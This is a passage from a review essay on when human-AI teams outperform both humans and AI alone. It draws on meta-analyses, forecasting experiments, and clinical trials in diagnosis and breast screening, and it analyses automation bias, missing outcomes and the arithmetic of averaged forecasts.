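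Stronger humans therefore seem to have an advantage at least partly because they start closer to the score they need to beat and can replace a wrong answer once they know it is wrong. There is only weak evidence that they are better at spotting bad advice without help.

Malone gave a slightly different version of the explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. He said that a human who outperforms the AI is probably also better than the AI at deciding which of them to trust. This raises the question of whether a team with a stronger AI would do better if the human did not make that choice. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis fixed the division of labour in advance:

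| Task | Division of labour | Human | AI | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing physiotherapy patients | Therapists give the AI feedback, and it makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | A model sends each image to the human or the AI | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts (out of 7) | The AI writes a draft, and the human edits it | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

These results reverse the general pattern. Both teams with a stronger AI outperformed the AI alone, while the team with a stronger human did worse than the human alone. Three experiments are too few to establish a rule, and their pooled effect is very uncertain (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). But they show that teams can achieve complementarity with a stronger AI when someone other than the person being advised decides how to use each member's contribution.

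### Feedback on outcomes

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the meta-analysis is too pessimistic because people can hardly learn when to trust an AI if they never find out which answers were right. They reviewed all 74 studies and recorded whether participants had a chance to learn. Participants typically completed about 30 trials in one session, without practice or feedback. Only 10 studies gave feedback on outcomes, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

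They then compared complementarity with and without feedback. The Bayes factor in the last column is how many times more likely the data are if feedback makes a difference than if it does not.

| | With feedback (g) | Without feedback (g) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 2.4 |
| AI with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 21 |
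| AI without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | 0.6 |

The best-supported estimate is the loss of 0.31 when people received explanations without feedback, which is based on 148 effect sizes and has an interval that excludes zero. The gain of 0.30 when people received both is much less supported, because it is based on only 24 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero or negative. The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger than the evidence that either explanations or feedback produces complementarity. Berger and colleagues interpret the difference to mean that explanations help only when people can check them against results.

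None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the comparison between studies with and without feedback is correlational. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that favoured the team. The researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, adjusting for one other moderator each time, and the association with feedback was in the same direction every time. This makes the result more credible, but a combination of differences, or one that nobody recorded, could still explain it.

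The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is one of the few with both feedback and explanations, but the researchers also deliberately chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. A moderator variable that codes only which member was stronger would not capture how close they were. Although participants received feedback, explanations brought no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence, which counts against the idea that feedback is enough to make explanations useful.

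The re-analysis may also understate the benefit, because most studies reported average scores over all trials, including the early ones, when participants had received little feedback. An experiment could settle the question by randomising both feedback and explanations and measuring accuracy in the later trials. Even if feedback proved effective, it would be hard to provide in work such as breast screening, where a missed cancer may go undetected for years.

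### Older systems, laboratory tasks and generative AI

All 370 effect sizes in the original meta-analysis come from laboratory or online experiments rather than routine work. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The results therefore apply mainly to AI advice and provide little evidence about averaging, deferral or other ways of combining human and AI predictions. The weighting also adds some noise because the researchers allowed for variation between participants but not for the number of cases, so an experiment with 15 images could count as much as one with 500.

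The AI systems are also old. Most were traditional models built for one task, and 65 effect sizes come from simulated AI. The average effect size rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, which might suggest that better AI or better designs were making complementarity easier to achieve.

Newer evidence does not support this hope. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, in which AI agents find papers, select those that qualify and extract the results. By 26 October 2026, they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. Teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight unusual experiments reduces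 the loss to 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

The second figure is based on far less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the effect sizes, or 9%, include a score for the AI alone, so most experiments on generative AI can't show whether the person added anything. Experiments that include this score may differ from the rest. Division of labour was again associated with better results (p = 0.031), but the researchers tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests.

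The automation could introduce errors. A second AI, from a different company, checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Thirty papers are too few to rule out occasional mistakes. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so we can probably learn little from it about the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

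### Recent experiments with all three scores

The inventory experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, from February 2026, is one of the clearer examples of complementarity. In each period of the game, players decide how much stock to order before they know the demand. Unsold stock costs money to store, and some deliveries arrive late or never. The score is profit as a share of what a shop could earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over. Each of the 69 participants played three games, each under a different arrangement, in random order.

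| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model decides, person gives guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

Taking the better of the second and third arrangements in each game gives a baseline of 0.484. People advised by both the formula and the language model beat it by 0.050, or 10.2%. The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.0001), but the test allows only for differences between participants, so it may not hold for other products or patterns of demand.

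Participants' orders suggest that the gain came from their adjustments to the language model's recommendations. In one game, some deliveries never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The language model sometimes made the same mistake, and participants corrected for it by ordering more than the model recommended. In another game, they ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached.

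The last row of the table shows that complementarity disappeared when the same group of students, working with the same language model, could only give occasional guidance. The human's final say was an advantage here, unlike in the experiments on physiotherapy and image classification. People and the language model were almost equally good at the game, so the final decision was not left to a much weaker team member. The researchers add that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could change the result.

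In the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with a chatbot than alone. They improved even with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored below the typical person, and on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. Copying the AI's answers could not have produced those gains. Conversation may let people learn something useful from a wrong answer, whereas the one-way advice in the older experiment by Bansal and colleagues didn't help when the AI was wrong. But the two experiments also used different questions, people and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of conversation.

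Shi and colleagues had less success on their eight sets of questions about AI safety. Raters who saw a list of the model's likely answers did worse than the model alone. In a second design, another model split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters then scored 64.5%, about one point more than that model alone, which could be due to chance. The model was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to the raters, but on a set of questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the answers, so the raters mostly reviewed its work.

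## Evidence from clinical diagnosis and screening

Medicine has some of the best evidence on human-AI teams, including trials with tens of thousands of patients. The conclusions a clinical study can support depend on whether the researchers know how the AI would have done alone, and on how many patients have a confirmed diagnosis.

| Design | Doctors without AI | AI alone | Patients with a known diagnosis |
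|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on past scans or written cases | Yes | If the researchers test it | All, if the answer key is right |
| Trial that randomises patients | Yes | Usually not | Those who have further tests or fall ill later |
| Paired trial, where doctors and an AI read the same scans separately | Yes | Partly | Mainly those whom doctors recall |
| Study of routine use | Usually only before the AI arrives | Rarely | Those who have further tests or fall ill later |

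### Radiologists and AI probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied how radiologists combined their reading of chest X-rays with an AI's probabilities. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses the study's data, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

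The radiologists answered in probabilities, so researchers could compare their answers with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

New odds = old odds × LRᵇ, with b = 1

LR is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as likely the AI is to give this output for a patient with the disease as for one without it. The exponent b measures how much weight a person gives the AI's output. It is 0 for someone who ignores the AI, and a value between 0 and 1 means that the person gives it too little weight, which economists call automation neglect.

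Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 0.25), and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6. Bayes' rule gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. If she underweights the AI's output, with b = 0.5, she reaches only 38%. Agarwal and his co-authors found this pattern, called automation neglect, among the radiologists, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports it too. The finding is consistent with the seven clinical datasets described earlier, in which members of the four unsuccessful teams kept their own answers in most disagreements.

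A doctor who has already noticed what the AI detected should adjust their judgment less than the formula prescribes, so a b below 1 is not necessarily a mistake. Researchers therefore need to estimate how much the doctor's information overlaps with the AI's before concluding that doctors neglect the AI.

Doctors may also change how they use an AI after working with it for months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots it reported, while others accepted nearly all of them.

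The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned to trust a reliable system, or that they stopped checking it. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two. If 80% of the AI's positive findings were right, ideal radiologists would reject the other 20%, and these radiologists would have gone from rejecting too many to rejecting too few.

### Language models and written cases

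Most trials of language models use written cases with known answers. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians with a language model were more accurate than physicians without one (Hedges' g 0.20, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.29). If physicians' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, this is a gain of 3 points. The pooled comparison is only with unassisted physicians, so it is evidence of augmentation but does not show whether the models alone would have scored higher than the assisted physicians.

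Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. They could pool only two or three for any one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Difference with a language model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or interpretive accuracy, as a ratio | 2 | 1.59 | 0.08 to 32.74 |
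| Combined score for diagnosis and management | 2 | +4.9 points | 0.7 to 9.1 |
| Time taken | 3 | +0.4 minutes | −4.2 to 5.0 |

The interval for accuracy is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. The result for combined scores is statistically significant, but the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41 (the 95% prediction interval).

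Some of the ten studies also tested the AI alone, and Wang and colleagues found that assisted clinicians did not always outperform it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the early trials, with 50 physicians. According to MedPath's summary, the model alone may reason better than physicians, but physicians need better ways of working with it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87%, and physicians working with it did not average higher, whichever order they worked in.

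Medical students did achieve complementarity in an experiment on rheumatology, the treatment of joint and autoimmune diseases. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. The students with the model also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for those with conventional resources.

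Physicians had the opposite result in ALLIANCE, a 2026 trial in the same specialty by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. The trial randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three published cases with either conventional resources or Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification for medical use. The figures below come from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

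| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional resources |
|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis right before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Top diagnosis right after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the final three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Physicians who looked things up in the usual way improved just as much as those who used the AI, so without a control group, the rise from 22.2% to 33.3% would have looked like a benefit of the AI. A study that only compares doctors before and after AI advice cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look. Doctors may also remember a case they have already seen, a problem that Li et al. (2026) acknowledge in their orthopaedic study, which repeated cases on the same day.

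The Prof. Valmed software alone was right 33.3% of the time, as often as the physicians who used it. This would be expected if most of them adopted its diagnosis, and the researchers' exploratory analysis found substantial over-reliance. After the physicians used the software, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose less, from 22% to 33%.

The time saved is the clearest result of the trial. It is less clear that accuracy stayed the same, because about 250 answers to three cases are too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points in either direction. The contrast with the students suggests that people may need to spend time questioning a model's answer to improve on it, but the two trials also used different participants, cases and software.

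### Wrong advice and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested physicians for it by giving them worthless advice that they could learn to ignore. In two online experiments, a total of 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, although the drug had the same effect on both groups. The physicians saw each patient's label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

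| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
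| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the label led physicians to withhold an effective drug. They left about 13 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, and treating them would have produced between six and seven more recoveries. In the second, physicians believed a useless drug worked, and worked better for the patients the AI had recommended.

The labels may have seemed right in the first experiment partly because physicians acted on them. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two labels. The difference in treatment rates can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered regardless of label or treatment. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people who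 often give a drug and often see recoveries come to believe that the drug causes the recoveries.

It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the AI at first, since they knew nothing else about the patients and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. But they failed to learn much from 60 outcomes. Their later ratings of the AI's reliability, which the researchers collected only in the first experiment, did not predict how they used the drug.

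The experiments had no group without labels, so they can't show how much accuracy physicians lost by having the AI. People can form false beliefs about a useless drug without any AI, and this may account for some of the error in the second experiment. But the difference between the two types of patient must come from the labels.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial that tests whether physicians who see some wrong recommendations from a large language model diagnose less accurately than physicians who see only correct ones. All of the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model.

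This design compares advice that contains errors with flawless advice, so the drop in accuracy it measures is larger than the harm of being misled. Suppose physicians are right on 70% of cases alone, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. On cases where one group gets wrong advice and the other gets correct advice, their accuracy differs by 35 points. Being misled accounts for 20 of these points, and the other 15 are the benefit of correct advice that the first group did not receive. At these rates, physicians would do better with the AI than without it if more than 57% of its advice was right (20/35).

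Clinical training seems to offer some protection against misleading AI explanations. In a study led by Orson Xu, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that wrong but fluent explanations swayed people with more clinical training much less, though they still had some effect.

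### A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening

The largest randomised trial to date took place in the Swedish screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial allocated about 106,000 women at random to this standard procedure or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI-supported procedure worked:

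1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations fell into each group.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after reading the images themselves.
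4. The software flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. The instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. Radiologists made every final decision, if necessary after a consensus meeting.

The AI therefore both advised the radiologists and determined how many of them would read each scan. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later added data on the cancers that screening had missed, called interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

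| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. They made 44% fewer readings, the same reduction as in the interim results for the first 80,000 women. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial mainly aimed to show that the rate would not be more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly succeeded.

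The Swedish trial is stronger evidence than the German study by Eisemann and colleagues because it used random allocation, whereas radiologists in the German study chose whether to use the AI viewer and for which scans. But the Swedish trial tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the risk scores, the marks or the instruction to recall the women at highest risk.

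The trial is good evidence of augmentation, because radiologists with AI caught more cancers than radiologists without it. But it can't show complementarity, because in neither group did the AI alone decide whom to recall. The trial's results would be the same whether the AI alone would have caught 77% or 84% of the cancers at the same specificity. In the first case, the radiologists would have added 3.5 percentage points to the AI's sensitivity, and in the second, they would have reduced it by 3.5 points.

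The trial can't yield RAIR or RSR either, because the radiologists saw the AI's risk score before they gave any verdict of their own.

### A paired trial with the AI as a separate reader

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the AI alone. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without access to the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists, who could now see the AI's findings, discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could work out from this what would have happened with different combinations of first readers.

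| First readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1,295 |
| The AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1,447 |

When the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, screening found 11 more cancers and led to 84 fewer unnecessary recalls. Compared with using the AI as the only first reader, adding a radiologist found 15 more cancers but led to 680 more unnecessary recalls, or about 45 for each extra cancer. Whether the team is better than the AI alone therefore depends on how many unnecessary recalls a screening programme will accept to find one more cancer.

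The number of cancers found can't show complementarity. When one flag is enough to send a scan for discussion, an extra reader, however poor, can raise the number of cancers found but can't lower it. Under such a rule, almost any team would seem complementary if judged by sensitivity alone.

The results in the AI-only row also depended on radiologists, who discussed the 3,162 women the AI flagged and decided which of them to recall. They dismissed most of the AI's false alarms. If the hospital had recalled every woman the AI flagged, it would have recalled almost four times as many.

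Subtracting the rows from one another shows how the radiologists treated flags from different readers.

| Who flagged the scan | Women | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 (22%) |
| One or both radiologists only | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 (3%) |
| The AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 (29%) |

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Those they did recall were about eight times as likely to have cancer as recalled women whom only radiologists had flagged. The radiologists seem to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags than on their colleagues'. The original paper suggests that they were reluctant to recall a woman when they knew that two colleagues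 had seen nothing suspicious.

This looks like under-reliance, but the table isn't enough to prove it. The 87 women may have been the only ones in their group with convincing signs of cancer, in which case recalling more women would have found few additional tumours. Nobody tested the other 1,811 women at the time, so we can't tell from the trial how many cancers the radiologists dismissed.

### Missing outcomes in screening

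Only women recalled after screening have further tests to confirm or rule out cancer. The Stockholm researchers could therefore count the cancers that each combination of readers found but not those it missed, so they could not calculate sensitivity. They planned to estimate sensitivity after 23 months of follow-up.

Testing an AI on old scans using only the cancers that radiologists found gives radiologists an unfair advantage. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* shows how large this advantage can be, using a sample that included both the cancers found at screening and those that appeared later.

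| | Flagged by the first radiologist | Flagged by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (1,479 cancers) | 85.3% | 78.6% |
| Interval cancers (562) | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| All cancers (2,041) | 63.7% | 63.7% |

The AI looks clearly worse than the radiologist on the cancers found at screening, but the two are exactly equal when all cancers are counted. The original readers' combined verdict has a sensitivity of 100% in the first row because that row includes only cancers they found. A radiologist-AI team could therefore never beat this baseline, even if it found many of the cancers the original readers missed.

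The AI flagged the scans of 24.7% of interval cancers, but this might not have led to an early diagnosis in every case. Radiologists might have dismissed the flags, as they usually did in Stockholm when only the AI had flagged a scan.

Missing outcomes also affect the sensitivity figures from the randomised trial. Gommers and colleagues could count a cancer only if screening found it or it appeared as an interval cancer. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the calculations are:

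- AI-supported reading: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Two radiologists: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The denominators differ (420 and 355), although random allocation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain part of it. The rest of the difference probably consists of cancers in the control group that neither screening nor symptoms had revealed. If the control group also had 420 cancers, its radiologists found only 62% of them.

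AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. How much the AI helped patients depends on what would have happened to the other cancers without it. Some would have been found at the next screening, so the AI brought the diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need.

Hernström and colleagues provide some evidence that the extra detections were useful. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were early cancers in situ, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade type than the control group. Results from the next screening round would help to show whether the AI only brought diagnoses forward, since the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find.

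### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy does not measure how much work the team requires. The two Swedish trials cut the number of initial readings by about half, but this does not mean they cut working hours by half. In Stockholm, replacing a radiologist with the AI would have saved 100,000 readings per 100,000 women and added 1,562 consensus discussions. Even if a discussion takes five times as long as a reading, as Dembrower and colleagues suppose, the added discussions would take only as long as about 7,800 readings.

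It also hides the trade-off between cancers found and false alarms. In a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, Elías-Cabot and colleagues let an AI clear all low-risk mammograms alone, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% compared with standard double reading. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For each extra cancer found, about six more women without cancer had to return for tests. The randomised Swedish trial found slightly more extra cancers per 1,000 women with hardly any extra false alarms, but it required a radiologist to read every scan.

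Patients care most about whether they live longer or suffer less, and few studies measure this. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined deaths after the hospital system introduced its software for pulmonary embolism. Mortality did not change, although the number of scans rose by 16% and the monthly number per radiologist nearly doubled. This makes a large harm less likely. But hospital patients die of many causes other than missed clots, so a small benefit or harm from the software could go undetected. Trials that last only a few months can also miss slow changes, such as the loss of skill that researchers have reported among endoscopists who use AI.

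Finally, someone has to be responsible for mistakes when an AI clears low-risk scans by itself and no doctor looks at most of the images. Dembrower and colleagues note that this arrangement raises questions about medical responsibility, public acceptance, radiologist training and the certification of AI systems. Elías-Cabot and colleagues also call for research on the legal position.

Requiring a doctor's approval for every decision makes it clearer who is responsible, but it does not guarantee that the doctor will catch the AI's errors. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare. The physicians tested by Vinas and colleagues were free to ignore the AI's labels and saw evidence that the labels were wrong, yet most kept following them. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors therefore needs to measure how often they do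 so, for example by adding cases with known answers to their normal work.

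## Evidence from forecasting world events and the weather

In most of the clinical studies, doctors gave a diagnosis or decided whether to recall a patient. Forecasters usually give a probability, so the simplest way to form a human-AI team is to average the two probabilities. Forecasts are also easier to check than screening decisions, because the outcome of an election or a storm is public regardless of what anyone predicted.

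### Averages of two probabilities

Suppose a human and an AI each forecast two events, and both events happen.

| | Human | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Second event | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Brier score (mean squared error, lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.0625 |

The average achieves complementarity, although it is not the best forecast for either event. A forecast of 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the total, but a forecast of 0.6 adds 0.16, and the average avoids errors that large.

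A short formula shows when this works. Let B_H and B_AI be the two Brier scores, and let D be the average squared difference between the two forecasts. Then

Brier score of the average = (B_H + B_AI) / 2 − D/4

In the example, D is 0.3² = 0.09, and 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625. Since D can't be negative, the average never does worse than the mean of the two scores, and it does better whenever the forecasts differ. To beat the better forecaster, however, it must also make up half the difference between the two scores:

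D > 2 × (worse score − better score)

Suppose instead that the human says 0.9 for both events and the AI says 0.6 for both. The forecasts differ as much as before, so D is still 0.09, and the average still scores 0.0625. But the AI is now further from the outcome than the human both times, and the human alone scores 0.01.

For yes-or-no events, D also can't exceed the sum of the two Brier scores, because any errors in the two forecasts are in the same direction, too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't. An equally weighted average therefore can't beat the better forecaster if the other's Brier score is at least three times as high.

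Giving the weaker forecaster a smaller weight, w, makes the condition easier to meet. The average then beats the better forecaster if (1 − w) × D is larger than the difference between their scores. In the second example, the average can't beat the better forecaster however little weight the AI gets, because the difference is 0.15 and D is only 0.09.

Averaged forecasts can also be too cautious. If two forecasters with unrelated evidence each raise their estimate of an event's probability from 50% to 70%, the Bayesian method described earlier gives 84%, but the average is 70%.

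### Early hybrid systems and language-model assistants

Before language models, researchers combined people's forecasts with those of statistical models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, held a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test such systems. One entrant, SAGE, combined human forecasts with machine forecasts, such as extrapolations from past data. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAGE beat its human-only baseline. It also describes Human Forest, a 2017 method in which people chose a set of comparable past events and looked up how often the outcome had occurred. People using it beat statistical models. The SAGE result is evidence of augmentation, but neither result shows complementarity.

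Schoenegger and colleagues then tested language models as assistants. They recruited 991 people online, who answered six questions about the future and could consult a chatbot throughout. The first group's chatbot had instructions based on the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It would break problems into parts and look for errors in its own reasoning. The researchers told the second group's chatbot to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events happen. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

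Both groups with the stronger model were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group, even though one group's assistant was overconfident. People may have used that assistant's information and discounted its numbers, or its biased forecasts may still have been better than those many of them would have made.

The control group used a weaker chatbot, so these figures measure the gain from using the stronger one instead. The gain over people with no chatbot would be larger if the weaker one helped the control group and smaller if it distracted them. The comparison also leaves out the stronger model's own forecasts, so it can't show complementarity.

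One of the six questions had an unusually large influence on the results. Without it, the gains were 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. The evidence that a strong model helped is therefore better than the evidence on whether its instructions mattered.

The researchers also worried that an assistant might make a crowd less accurate while improving each member. For a crowd, the formula above becomes

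Brier score of the crowd's average = average individual score − average variance of the forecasts

If everyone gets the same number from the same chatbot, their forecasts vary less and averaging them helps less. The researchers had predicted such a loss, but their data did not consistently support that prediction.

### The Polymarket pilot

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, July 2026), a pilot study, looked more closely at how people use the advice. It used questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The main study had 78 participants in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had access to one of four language models. Each team considered ten questions from a pool of 30 on economics, international relations and business, and each member entered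 a separate forecast.

Afterwards, Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had worked. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so someone who always says 50% gets 25.

| | People | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| Used the model to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
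| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 | – |
| Market price | – | 3.5 | – |

Of the 42 people with AI, 33 either deferred to the model or used it to confirm what they already thought. Those who used it for confirmation made worse forecasts on average than if they had said 50% every time. Only the other nine, who reasoned with the model, did better than the models alone, the best of which scored 4.6. Their advantage over the average model was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Their average score was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming describes them as matching or exceeding it.

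According to the study's summary, people who deferred also matched the model, yet their error was nearly twice the models' average. Someone who copied every answer would have matched the model's score, so these participants must have changed some answers for the worse or copied less than their label implies. Copying seems to explain their advantage over people without AI. In a separate pool of 30 participants, whose model asked questions instead of giving answers, people of the same type scored 14.9.

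Together, the 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models. This is the usual pattern of some augmentation without complementarity. Comparing people with and without AI is more informative than comparing the three styles, because Ming assigned teams to work with or without AI but did not assign styles. The nine successful people also differed from the others in curiosity and intellectual humility, and might have forecast well with any method. Some of them may have been teammates who discussed the same questions, so their results may not be independent.

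The confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow. The interval for people without AI implies that their individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, even though each score came from only ten questions. A well-calibrated forecaster who always gave the more likely outcome 82% would average about the same score, but her scores on sets of ten questions would have a standard deviation of about 8 points from luck alone. Ming acknowledges the low variance but does not explain it. A larger replication, with the categories fixed in advance, is in preparation.

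Simple averaging would probably not have helped these participants. With scores of 0.147 for people and 0.055 for the models, an equal average beats the model only if D exceeds 0.184, and D can't be more than 0.202. For D to be that large, the human and the model would have to disagree by more than 40 percentage points on a typical question, with one of them almost exactly right each time.

### AI forecasters and the best human forecasters

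A human-AI team has to beat the AI working alone, and that has become much harder. Schoenegger and colleagues note that GPT-4, released in March 2023, did not do significantly better than guessing in a real forecasting tournament.

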